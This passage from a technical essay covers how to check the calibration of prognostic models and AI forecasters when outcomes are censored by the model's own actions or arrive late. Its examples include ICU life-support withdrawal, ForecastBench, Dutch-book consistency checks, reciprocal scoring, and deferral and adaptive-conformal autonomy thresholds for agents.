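The recorded frequencies match both forecasts, so the calibration error is zero, although the model understates the second group's chance of recovery by a factor of ten. Of the 360 patients whose life support was withdrawn, 72 would have recovered if treatment had continued. Their deaths improve the model's Brier score for the group from 0.19, the score if everyone had been treated, to 0.02.

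This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it also makes better models look worse. A model that correctly gave the second group a 20% chance would look 18 percentage points too optimistic on these records. Mertens and colleagues warn that the errors of old prognostic tests carry over to new ones in this way, even if the treating doctors never see the new test's results.

Retraining can make the bias worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital has a machine that oxygenates the blood, but reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then puts the chance for such patients at 0%.

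The error is visible in the table because 8 of the 40 patients whose treatment continued, or 20%, recovered. In practice, patients whose treatment continues are rarely so representative, because families and doctors tend to continue treatment when they see some reason for hope, and that reason may not be in the data.

### Calibration for something that did not happen

A counterfactual is what would have happened under a different action, which *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) calls a hypothetical intervention. Let Y₁ be 1 if the patient would recover with continued treatment and 0 otherwise. A forecast meant to guide withdrawal has to be calibrated for Y₁, so that 2% of the patients given a 2% chance would recover if treatment continued. The recorded outcome equals Y₁ only for patients whose treatment continued. In the example,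 the model is calibrated for the recorded outcome but not for Y₁.

Good calibration both before and after a model comes into use is therefore not reassuring. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) consider a simple setting in which doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced. They prove that the model can be calibrated in both periods only if it changed no treatment decisions, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A model that prompts doctors to prevent an emergency it predicted will look too pessimistic afterwards.

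Ranking scores can mislead too. In an example by van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model correctly predicts that cancer patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the others. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. Without it, patients with these tumors die even sooner, and the model's ranking score rises because it now separates the two groups better.

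Forecasts of what happens under current practice also don't show whether a treatment works. *2-Step Agent* (2026) constructs a case in which the same predictor is perfectly calibrated whether the treatment helps or does an equal amount of harm.

### Ten ways to fill in the missing outcomes

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tested how much the treatment of missing outcomes affects a model. They had 1,026 patients with known outcomes and 1,650 who died after withdrawal, and for most of the latter they also had three experts' estimates of the chance of recovery. They trained the same kind of model in ten ways. Six are shown here, with the share of withdrawn patients to whom each model gives at most a 1% chance, a threshold that doctors often use when deciding whether to continue:

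| Treatment of withdrawn patients in training | Chance of ranking a known recovery above a known non-recovery | Withdrawn patients at 1% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 92.5% | 30% |
| Count them all as non-recoveries | 92.5% | 52% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 92.4% | 23% |
| Use each expert's estimate | 92.7% | 7% |
| Use the most optimistic expert | 92.6% | 0.6% |
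| Add only those whom all experts put at 1% or below | 92.4% | 44% |

The known outcomes give no reason to prefer any of these models, yet the choice of model determines whether the predictions would support withdrawal for almost nobody, for half of the group, or for some number in between. For 323 patients, or 19.6%, one of the ten models gave a chance of at most 1% while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so shifting all the probabilities up or down would not reconcile them. For one patient, the model based on the most optimistic expert predicted a chance above 70%, while the model based on similar patients predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

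Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an analyst can't recalibrate each model against outcomes, as she ordinarily would, because no one knows whether the patients withdrawn from life support would have recovered.

### Scoring certain and uncertain patients separately

Shen and colleagues propose evaluating certain and uncertain cases differently. They score forecasts for the certain cases against observed outcomes. For each uncertain case, they compare the forecast with the average estimate of three to five experts who reviewed the patient's record.

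The experts chose from seven steps: no chance, up to 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25%, 25–50%, and more than 50%. The study converts each step to the top of its range, and the last one to 75%. It then trains a neural network to minimize

error on certain cases + λ × average squared distance from the experts,

where a larger λ pulls the forecasts for uncertain patients closer to the experts' estimates. A second setting gives extra weight to the observed non-recoveries.

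| Model | Ranking, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Average distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, certain cases only | 87% | 0.120 | 40.5 points |
| Decision trees with expert averages | 88% | 0.173 | 16.4 points |
| Neural network, certain cases only | 88% | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
| Neural network, moderate alignment | 88% | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
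| Neural network, strong alignment | 88% | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The three neural networks rank the certain cases equally well, but their forecasts for the uncertain cases are very different. Aligning a network with the experts makes its probabilities for the certain cases worse. Of the certain patients, 68% recovered, so always forecasting 68% would give a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than the score of either aligned network.

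Some of this loss of accuracy comes from the extra weight on non-recoveries, which is 8 in the moderate version and 32 in the strong one. Counting each non-recovery 32 times would by itself turn a 68% chance of recovery into a forecast of about 6%. But the decision trees, which have no such weight, also lose accuracy on the certain cases when they learn from the experts.

Known outcomes and expert estimates conflict. In Elmer and colleagues' data, 63 of the 300 patients in the deepest coma category with a known outcome recovered (21%). Another 951 patients in that category have uncertain outcomes, and across all uncertain cases the experts' median estimate of the chance of recovery was at most 1%. The models use only nine early facts about each patient, such as age and heart rhythm, which are often too few to distinguish the two groups, so their predictions fall between the two figures. The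 experts also saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity, so their pessimism may have been justified, but it may also have been excessive, and there is no way to determine which from the records.

A network can also match the experts closely by forecasting a low chance of recovery for every patient, because most of the experts' estimates are close to zero. The strongly aligned network lowered its forecasts even for the patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance.

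### What agreement with experts can show

Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists to estimate how likely each patient would have been to wake and leave the hospital alive if treatment had continued. The specialists all agreed that the chance was below 1% in 36% of cases and at least 1% in 16%. In the remaining 48%, they disagreed about whether it reached 1%.

These estimates are useful for finding doubtful cases. If a model gives a patient a 0.5% chance and two specialists say 10%, the doctors have a reason to wait. The experts were also consistent, though that doesn't show they were right. When they saw 34 cases again at least a year later, the median change was zero steps.

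The study's one test against actual outcomes used 30 patients who had recovered. The experts, who didn't know this, gave all of them a chance of recovery above 25%. This shows that the experts can recognize a patient who is doing well, but not that patients they put at 1% recover 1% of the time. Elmer and colleagues say they can't reliably assess the experts' calibration for most cases.

As with the child-protection experts, agreement can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. The specialists knew that the uncertain patients had died, and they had trained in a field where withdrawing treatment hides mistakes. They all gave 518 patients a 1% or lower chance of recovery, which implies that at most about five would have recovered with continued treatment. If the true chance was 5%, about 26 would have. Adding more experts with the same training wouldn't reveal such an error. The same problem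 arises if an operator uses reviewers' agreement to decide when an agent can act alone.

Even the conversion from steps to percentages can affect a decision. If two experts say "no chance" for a patient and a third says 1–5%, the average is 1.7% using the top of the range and 0.3% using the bottom. Shen and colleagues found that changing the conversion barely altered their comparison of models, but they tested average distance, and this patient's estimate would still cross the 1% threshold.

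### Evidence from patients whose treatment continued

Researchers can't continue treatment for everyone to check the forecasts because, as Mertens and colleagues explain, this could leave patients in the condition that they and their families wanted to avoid. Some evidence comes from patients whose doctors continued treatment anyway.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and didn't have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs in the first week were unreliable. Of 24 patients without certain eye reflexes, 5 recovered well. None of the 16 patients with two or more warning signs by day 14 had a good outcome. Studies in Korea and Italy, where withdrawal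 was rare or absent, also found no good outcomes among patients with two such signs.

This is better evidence for combining tests and waiting than any panel's opinion, but it isn't enough to confirm a forecast of a 1% chance of recovery. With no recoveries among 16 patients, the true chance could still be as high as 17%. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300 such patients with no recoveries. The study also excluded 39 patients because their treatment was withdrawn early. They had worse test results than the patients who stayed in, so applying the findings to them requires a further assumption.

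A randomized trial can show whether using a model helps patients. Some hospitals receive its forecasts, others don't, and researchers compare their recovery rates, so nobody needs to know what would have happened to a particular person. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are slow and costly, and the model may be out of date by the end. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a system that learns from its own decisions should give less weight to outcomes they influenced. That slows the feedback loop, but the remaining outcomes still come mostly from patients who seemed worth treating.

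### Cancelled orders, closed accounts and blocked messages

An AI agent creates the same gap whenever its action prevents the event it predicted:

| Action | What the log shows afterwards | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order as likely fraud | No chargeback | Whether the buyer would have paid |
| Close an account to prevent abuse | No further abuse | Whether the owner would have broken the rules |
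| Block a message as dangerous | No harm to the recipient | Whether it would have caused any |

If the operator counts the absence of harm as a success, every cancellation will count as correct, even if the agent cancels orders at random.

In many of these cases, the operator, unlike the hospital, can let some through. Suppose an agent's cancellations are normally correct 90% of the time, and each month the operator ships a random 50 of the orders it would have cancelled. She would expect about 5 of them to come from honest buyers, or 15 if the agent's accuracy fell to 70%. Once the payments had cleared, an alarm set at 10 honest buyers would go off in about 2% of normal months and 96% of months at the lower accuracy.

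If letting a case through could cause serious harm, the operator can sometimes take a reversible action, such as freezing an account until its owner responds or holding a message for review. This gives her time to collect evidence before the outcome is lost.

She can also change what the agent predicts. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting something observable that still helps with the decision, such as how experts assessed similar cases. For example, a reviewer can read a blocked message and decide whether it broke the rules, so the agent's 95% confidence that the reviewer will say it did can be checked within a day. But this tests only whether the agent can predict the reviewer's judgment, so the agent could pass while blocking many messages that would have harmed nobody.

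## Forecasts of distant events: checks before the answer is known

A forecast about 2035 can eventually be checked against what happened, but by then people may have stopped using the model that made it. Someone who wants to rely on the forecast today can measure the model's calibration on questions that resolve sooner, and can check whether its forecasts have the properties that calibrated forecasts must have whatever the outcome.

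### Questions that nobody can answer yet

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public test made up only of questions about the future, so the answers can't have been in any model's training data. Every two weeks, it releases 1,000 questions from two kinds of source. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on an event or estimate its chance. Dataset questions are made by applying a template to public statistics, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each dataset question, a forecaster gives eight probabilities, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

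The system scores a dataset question when its date arrives. Until a market question has an answer, the system uses the crowd's latest forecast as a proxy outcome and scores the model's forecast by its squared distance from it. This works well if the crowd is calibrated, but it rewards agreement even when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the crowd forecasts 60% and the true chance is 40%. A model that forecasts 40% gets an interim score of 0.04, and one that copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Once the answers are in, their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.28, so the first model does better.

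Some models copy the market prices in their prompts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

### Models against expert forecasters

The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They beat every model in 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, whose Brier score of 0.101 was behind the superforecasters' 0.081. According to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, they still led the nearest AI system on market questions by about 0.039 to 0.059 in April 2026.

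In July 2026 the institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, combines several models with automated searches and ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values don't establish equality, because a modest real gap could also produce them. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions they never answered.

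A direct contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

A model can match the best human forecasters without adding anything to a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's 527 entries with the prices they had been shown and found that none had beaten the price after correction for the number of tests. Two forecasters with equal Brier scores can also differ in calibration.

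### Probabilities that have to fit together

Suppose an agent gives a 30% chance that a group of countries will sign a treaty by the end of 2034. Asked separately, it gives a 25% chance that they will sign it by the end of 2035. These forecasts can't both be right, because a treaty signed by the end of 2034 will also have been signed by the end of 2035.

A bettor can treat each probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 dollar if the event happens. She sells the agent the 2034 contract for 30 cents and buys the 2035 contract from it for 25 cents, which leaves her with 5 cents.

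| When the countries sign | Contract she sold | Contract she bought | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2034 | −$1 | +$1 | +$0.05 |
| During 2035 | 0 | +$1 | +$1.05 |
| Later or never | 0 | 0 | +$0.05 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins in every case. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest sure profit per dollar staked. In this example, that profit is 2.5 cents, because the bettor makes 5 cents on two 1-dollar contracts. It also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, which here means moving each by 2.5 points, to 27.5%.

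Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave 40% to a small fall the next day, 38% to a small rise and 82% to one or the other, which should have been 78%. A bettor could exploit such inconsistencies for a guaranteed profit, which averaged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise this profit tenfold. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some models may have seen the actual returns in training.

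These checks don't require outcomes, so an operator can repeat them on the day she switches to a new model. If the new model's forecasts are much less coherent, she has a warning years before the first one resolves.

### Does inconsistency predict inaccuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by applying ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models. The questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, and the researchers already had the answers. For each check, they calculated the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency, measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee, and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

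| Check | Market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question, reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. On one set, forecasters who did better on the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, tended to be less accurate. With so few forecasters, some of this is probably chance. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, and the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the bottom row. A second measure, which expresses inconsistency in standard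 deviations, had higher correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66.

These correlations can help an operator choose between models, but they don't tell her whether events given 80% happen 80% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with nearby consistent ones and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. The treaty example shows why any gain can be small. Moving both forecasts to 27.5% improves the sum of their two Brier scores whatever happens, but if the countries never sign, the sum falls only from 0.1525 to 0.1513, and the forecast for 2035 gets slightly worse.

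In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They trained a small model to read what a GPT-5.1 forecaster had written about a group of related questions and to revise the probabilities together. This cut inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved it by 6.6%, so much of the benefit may come from extra thinking about each question. Platt scaling, which had greatly improved the customer service agents' scores, made the Brier score slightly worse and raised one measure of inconsistency by 28%.

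### How much a forecast should move

If a forecaster updates a probability every month, someone can check the series of forecasts before the event. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares movement with uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and uncertainty reduction is how much it falls from the first forecast to the last.

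If a forecast changes from p to p′, a little algebra gives

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

If a forecaster is calibrated given everything it has seen so far, including its own earlier forecasts, it can't expect its next forecast, p′, to be higher or lower than its present one, p, because it would already have made the change. The average of p − p′ is therefore zero, and expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. This holds for any series of probabilities for one event, including the confidence an agent states at each step of a run.

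Take a forecast that goes from 50% to 70% and back to 50%. The movement is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the uncertainty reduction is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. This looks like a forecaster who overreacted to some news and then had to retreat. But a perfectly rational forecaster could have followed the same path if each of two pieces of news was equally likely to move the forecast up or down by 20 points:

| Path | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
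|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 70% → 90% | 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 50% → 70% → 50% | 1/4 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 50% → 30% → 50% | 1/4 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 50% → 30% → 10% | 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Half of the paths end where they began, yet movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.08, so a single path that returns to its start does not show miscalibration. With 100 unrelated questions, about 50 forecasts should return to 50%. If 75 did, movement would exceed uncertainty reduction by an average of 0.04, which is five standard errors. A single path can be conclusive only if it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a calibrated forecast starting at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, which would take 52 changes of 20 points.

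The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. Prices on a large sports betting market passed the test after they removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

A further complication is that language models often give different answers to the same question. If those answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the noise adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the expected movement at every step but nothing to the uncertainty reduction. Over twelve monthly updates it adds 0.06, which is large given that the total reduction can't exceed 0.25. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that this would make a rational agent seem to overreact. Averaging four answers at each step would cut the added movement to a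 quarter.

Forecasts can also have the opposite fault, moving too little for the confidence they gain. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' opinions at the start and end of their reasoning, using another model to judge how strongly each text favored a conclusion. The opinions tended to shift further in the direction they already leaned. If forecasts that start at 70% rise by an average of 3 points, and those that start at 30% fall by 3, the starting forecast predicts the change, which should be impossible. On questions with known answers, models that showed this tendency more strongly had worse Brier scores.

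### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters immediately by comparing their forecasts with each other's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the organizers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and base each person's prize on how close she comes to the other team's median forecast. If she expects the other team to look hard for the truth, her best guess at their median is her own best guess at the truth.

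The scheme depends on that expectation. If everyone expects everyone else to answer zero without doing any work, answering zero wins the prize. The scheme also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that others lack. A forecaster who has read an obscure report and believes the chance is 70% should still say 50% if she thinks the other team hasn't seen the report and will say 50%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%.

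A June 2021 experiment tested the idea on 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The answers were known within four weeks. The accuracy group could win prizes for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal group for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which also took into account the width of the ranges people gave, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

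The experiment shows that the prospect of being compared with skilled forecasters can motivate people about as well as the prospect of an answer. It doesn't show that the method works when the skilled forecasters are wrong. As with the coma specialists' estimates, agreement among the forecasters can't reveal an error they share. AI forecasters may be especially prone to shared errors, since many learn from the same text and search the same news.

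### A wrong forecaster that passes

Suppose an agent gives each of 100 unrelated events in 2035 a 20% chance of happening and an 80% chance of not happening. Each pair of forecasts adds up to 100%, so a bettor has no sure profit. The agent never changes its forecasts, so movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, which passes the movement test. Every other forecaster agrees with it, so its reciprocal score is perfect. If 40 of the events then happen, the agent's Brier score is 0.28, whereas a forecast of 40% for each event would have scored 0.24.

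The movement test eventually detects the agent's miscalibration, but only by using the outcomes, which the operator wanted to do without. When the outcomes arrive, each forecast jumps from 20% to 0% or 100%. The average movement is then 0.28, while the average uncertainty reduction is only 0.16.

More varied consistency checks would catch some bad forecasters. An agent that says 50% to everything passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but it fails a check on three candidates for one office, because their chances add up to 150%. Consistency checks can't catch a forecaster who is certain of one detailed but mistaken picture of the future because, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, such dogmatism is coherent.

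Real forecasters can also agree and be wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, at 5% for the year. AI did solve one. Events given a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who privately believed the chance was 50% would have lost points by saying so.

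### From short questions to long ones

A model can appear calibrated on questions a month ahead and still be far off on questions years ahead, because a small error in a monthly probability compounds. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any month and the model puts the chance at 1%. Over 200 one-month questions, the model's forecasts imply two events and about four occur, a difference that could easily be chance. Over three years, the true probability is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or 52%, while a 1% monthly chance implies 30%, so the error grows from one percentage point to more than 20.

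There is little evidence on real forecasts of distant events. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but it began in 2024, so the answers to its first three-year questions are due in 2027. Good Judgment notes that most of the resolved questions have the shortest horizons.

The closest human evidence comes from a 2022 tournament on long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds the two groups equally accurate overall. This result would give no reason to prefer either group's longer forecasts, even if accuracy over three years carried over to a century. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock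 recommend reciprocal scoring for such risks, but acknowledge that the gains may be limited to the next one to five years.

Skill at one kind of question doesn't necessarily carry over to another, either. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. An agent choosing between actions needs this kind of forecast.

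Long-range forecasts also provide evidence slowly because one surprise can affect many of them. If 100 outcomes in 2035 have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence of calibration as nine independent outcomes. A single war or invention could make most of a model's forecasts wrong, and another decade would have to pass before anyone could tell whether that was bad luck.

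While waiting for distant outcomes, an operator can record forecasts of the same events at several dates and measure calibration separately at 30 days, 90 days and a year before the outcome. If the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency grows from 1 percentage point at 30 days to 4 at a year, she has good reason not to trust the model's stated confidence at five years. She can get a second opinion on the longer-range forecasts from a human reviewer, but the reviewer probably has no calibration record at that range either. She may do better to limit the agent to decisions that she can revise as the shorter-range forecasts resolve.

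## Queries passed to busy human experts: setting a threshold on late feedback

The cancer doctors chose their cut-off using a fixed set of past patients. An operator with a new agent may have no such record, so she has to set the autonomy threshold while the agent is working and adjust it as outcomes come in. Often she learns the outcomes only of cases that the agent passes to human experts, who may have a backlog.

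### When a review is worth the wait

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question itself or defers it to experts. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and its confidence is the share that agree with the most common one. The experts supply the correct answer to a deferred question once they reach it in the queue, but nobody learns whether the model was right on the questions it answered itself.

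If we set the cost of a wrong answer at 100 dollars, a review in the main experiment costs 25 dollars, and each question in the queue costs another 3 dollars per round. One question arrives per round, and the experts finish one in 35% of rounds. With instant reviews, the cost rule for the invoice agent would have the model defer only if its chance of being right is below 75%. But a question sent to an empty queue waits 1.9 rounds on average, which adds almost 6 dollars and lowers the threshold to 69%. If three others are already waiting, the average wait is 10.4 rounds, which raises the total cost to 56 dollars and lowers the threshold to 44%. The best threshold is even lower if deferring the question would delay later ones.

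In a separate simulation, where an error cost eight times as much as a review, slower experts led to much lower thresholds:

| Chance that the experts finish a question in a round | Average threshold | Correct answers, including the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 77% |
| 40% | 51% | 84% |
| 60% | 66% | 91% |
| 80% | 76% | 96% |
| 100% | 88% | 99% |

The queue averaged less than one question in every row, because the model answered more questions itself when the experts were slow. An operator who watched only the queue's length would miss the extra errors.

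### Starting from a pessimistic estimate

These thresholds apply to the model's true accuracy at each level of confidence, which the system has to learn from the experts' answers. If it estimates that accuracy as the share of reviewed answers that were right, the estimate can stay wrong permanently. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some level and the threshold is 69%. There is a 38% chance that at least 7 of the first 10 reviewed answers are right. The system would then stop deferring at that level, and because outcomes come only from deferred questions, no later outcome could correct the estimate. The lasting errors are therefore cases of misplaced trust, rather than needless refusals as with loans.

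The method that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, instead uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the record. If a share h of n reviewed answers were right, this is the lowest q for which

n × [h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where T is the total number of rounds. The expression in square brackets measures how badly q fits the record. With 100,000 rounds, 45 right answers out of 50 give an estimate of 56%, and 450 out of 500 give 81%. A level with a record of 90% needs about 115 reviews before its estimate passes 69%. An estimate that is too low corrects itself, because it sends more questions to the experts and so produces more outcomes.

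Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal policy that knows every accuracy in advance. If the accuracies are clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the worst case it grows roughly with the square root, so four times as many rounds roughly double the total regret and halve the regret per round. They prove that no method can do much better.

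The experiments tested two sizes of the model Qwen3 on two sets of math problems and one set of medical exam questions. On the math problems, agreement between the 20 answers was informative, and a system that treated agreement as the probability of being correct did about as well as KL-PBD. On the medical questions, accuracy barely varied with agreement unless all 20 answers agreed, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time. The system that treated agreement as a probability had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of a less cautious version of KL-PBD on these questions. That version of KL-PBD did best in all six tests.

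The analysis assumes that the experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. If an update made the model worse at a level that the system already trusted, no outcomes from that level would arrive to show it.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't assume that conditions stay the same. It adjusts prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. The rule, as El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, describe it, keeps a running error level and changes it after every outcome:

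new level = old level + γ × (target error rate − error),

where the error is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.018, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.002. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level can stay roughly where it is only if about one interval in ten misses.

An autonomy threshold moves in the opposite direction. Suppose it starts at 90%. Each wrong action that the agent takes alone raises it by 1.8 points, and every other decision lowers it by 0.2 points. Once the threshold is above 100%, the agent does nothing alone and can't make an error, so the threshold falls. It can therefore never exceed 101.8%. Rising from 90% to that limit takes 5.9 more errors than the target allows, so 1,000 decisions can include at most 105 wrong actions, however the cases turn out.

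That limit counts reviewed decisions as free of error. If the agent acts alone on 200 of the 1,000 cases and gets half of them wrong, those 100 errors still meet the 10% target. The operator could apply the rule only to actions the agent takes alone, which would limit the error rate among them. But if the threshold then rose above 100%, the agent would stop acting alone, and the threshold would stay there. To bring it down, she would have to check whether the agent's proposals in the reviewed cases were right.

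The rule also doesn't check calibration. Even if the agent's stated confidence were random, the rule would meet its target by sending enough cases for review.

### Outcomes that arrive late

El Halabi and Brandt study the case where each outcome arrives τ steps after the prediction, so the outcome of step t sets the level for step t + τ. With a delay of five, the outcome of step 1 affects step 6, the outcome of step 6 affects step 11, and so on. Steps 2, 7 and 12 belong to a separate sequence with its own level. The delayed rule is therefore equivalent to five interleaved copies of the ordinary rule, each updated with a fifth of the outcomes.

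This lets them apply the standard proof to each copy and add up the results. If every copy starts at the 10% target, the average error rate after T steps differs from the target by at most

τ × (0.9/γ + 1)/T.

With a step size of 0.02, this is 46τ/T. Without delay (τ = 1), 4,600 steps are enough to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target, but a delay of 30 raises that number to 138,000.

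A single threshold that moves whenever any outcome arrives has a better guarantee. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound that adds the delay to 1/γ instead of multiplying the two. For the same delay and step size, and a threshold between 0 and 1, the bound is 80/T, so 8,000 steps are enough to bring it down to 0.01. For the autonomy threshold in the example, a single threshold lowers the largest possible excess from 177 errors to 32. About 5 of those 32 errors raise the threshold to 100%, and the other 27 come from decisions the agent makes before feedback on the earlier errors arrives.

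### Delay compared with memory

Late feedback helps only if conditions are still similar when it arrives. El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the delay-to-memory ratio, τ/L, where τ is the delay and L is the time it takes for the correlation between past and present to fall to 37%. If neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.95, L is 19.5 steps. A delay of 10 steps then gives a ratio of 0.5, and the correlation is still 0.60 when the outcome arrives. If neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.6, the same delay gives a ratio of 5, and the correlation falls below 0.01.

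They simulated several kinds of forecast error with delays of 1 to 40 steps and scored the intervals for both width and misses. If the ratio were all that mattered, the scores for short-lived and long-lived patterns would fall on one curve when plotted against it. The table shows how much the ratio reduced the scatter compared with plotting against the delay alone:

| What persists over time | Reduction in scatter |
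|---|---|
| The errors themselves | 79% |
| Only their typical size | 46% |
| A hidden state that changes their spread | 27% |
| A hidden state that changes their average and spread | 10% |
| A hidden state that changes their average | 9% |

In the first row, large steps worked best when the ratio was below about 1, because recent errors still helped predict the next one. Near 1, the best step size dropped sharply, often to the smallest tested. When errors were independent, delay made no difference, and larger steps worsened scores by up to 7%.

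The hidden states switched at random between two conditions, which is probably closest to an agent whose error rate jumps when a supplier changes its invoices. There the ratio was a poor guide to overall performance, but it was useful for judging when to adjust the intervals to the current state. For that judgment, the ratio reduced the scatter by more than 80% in both cases where the spread changed.

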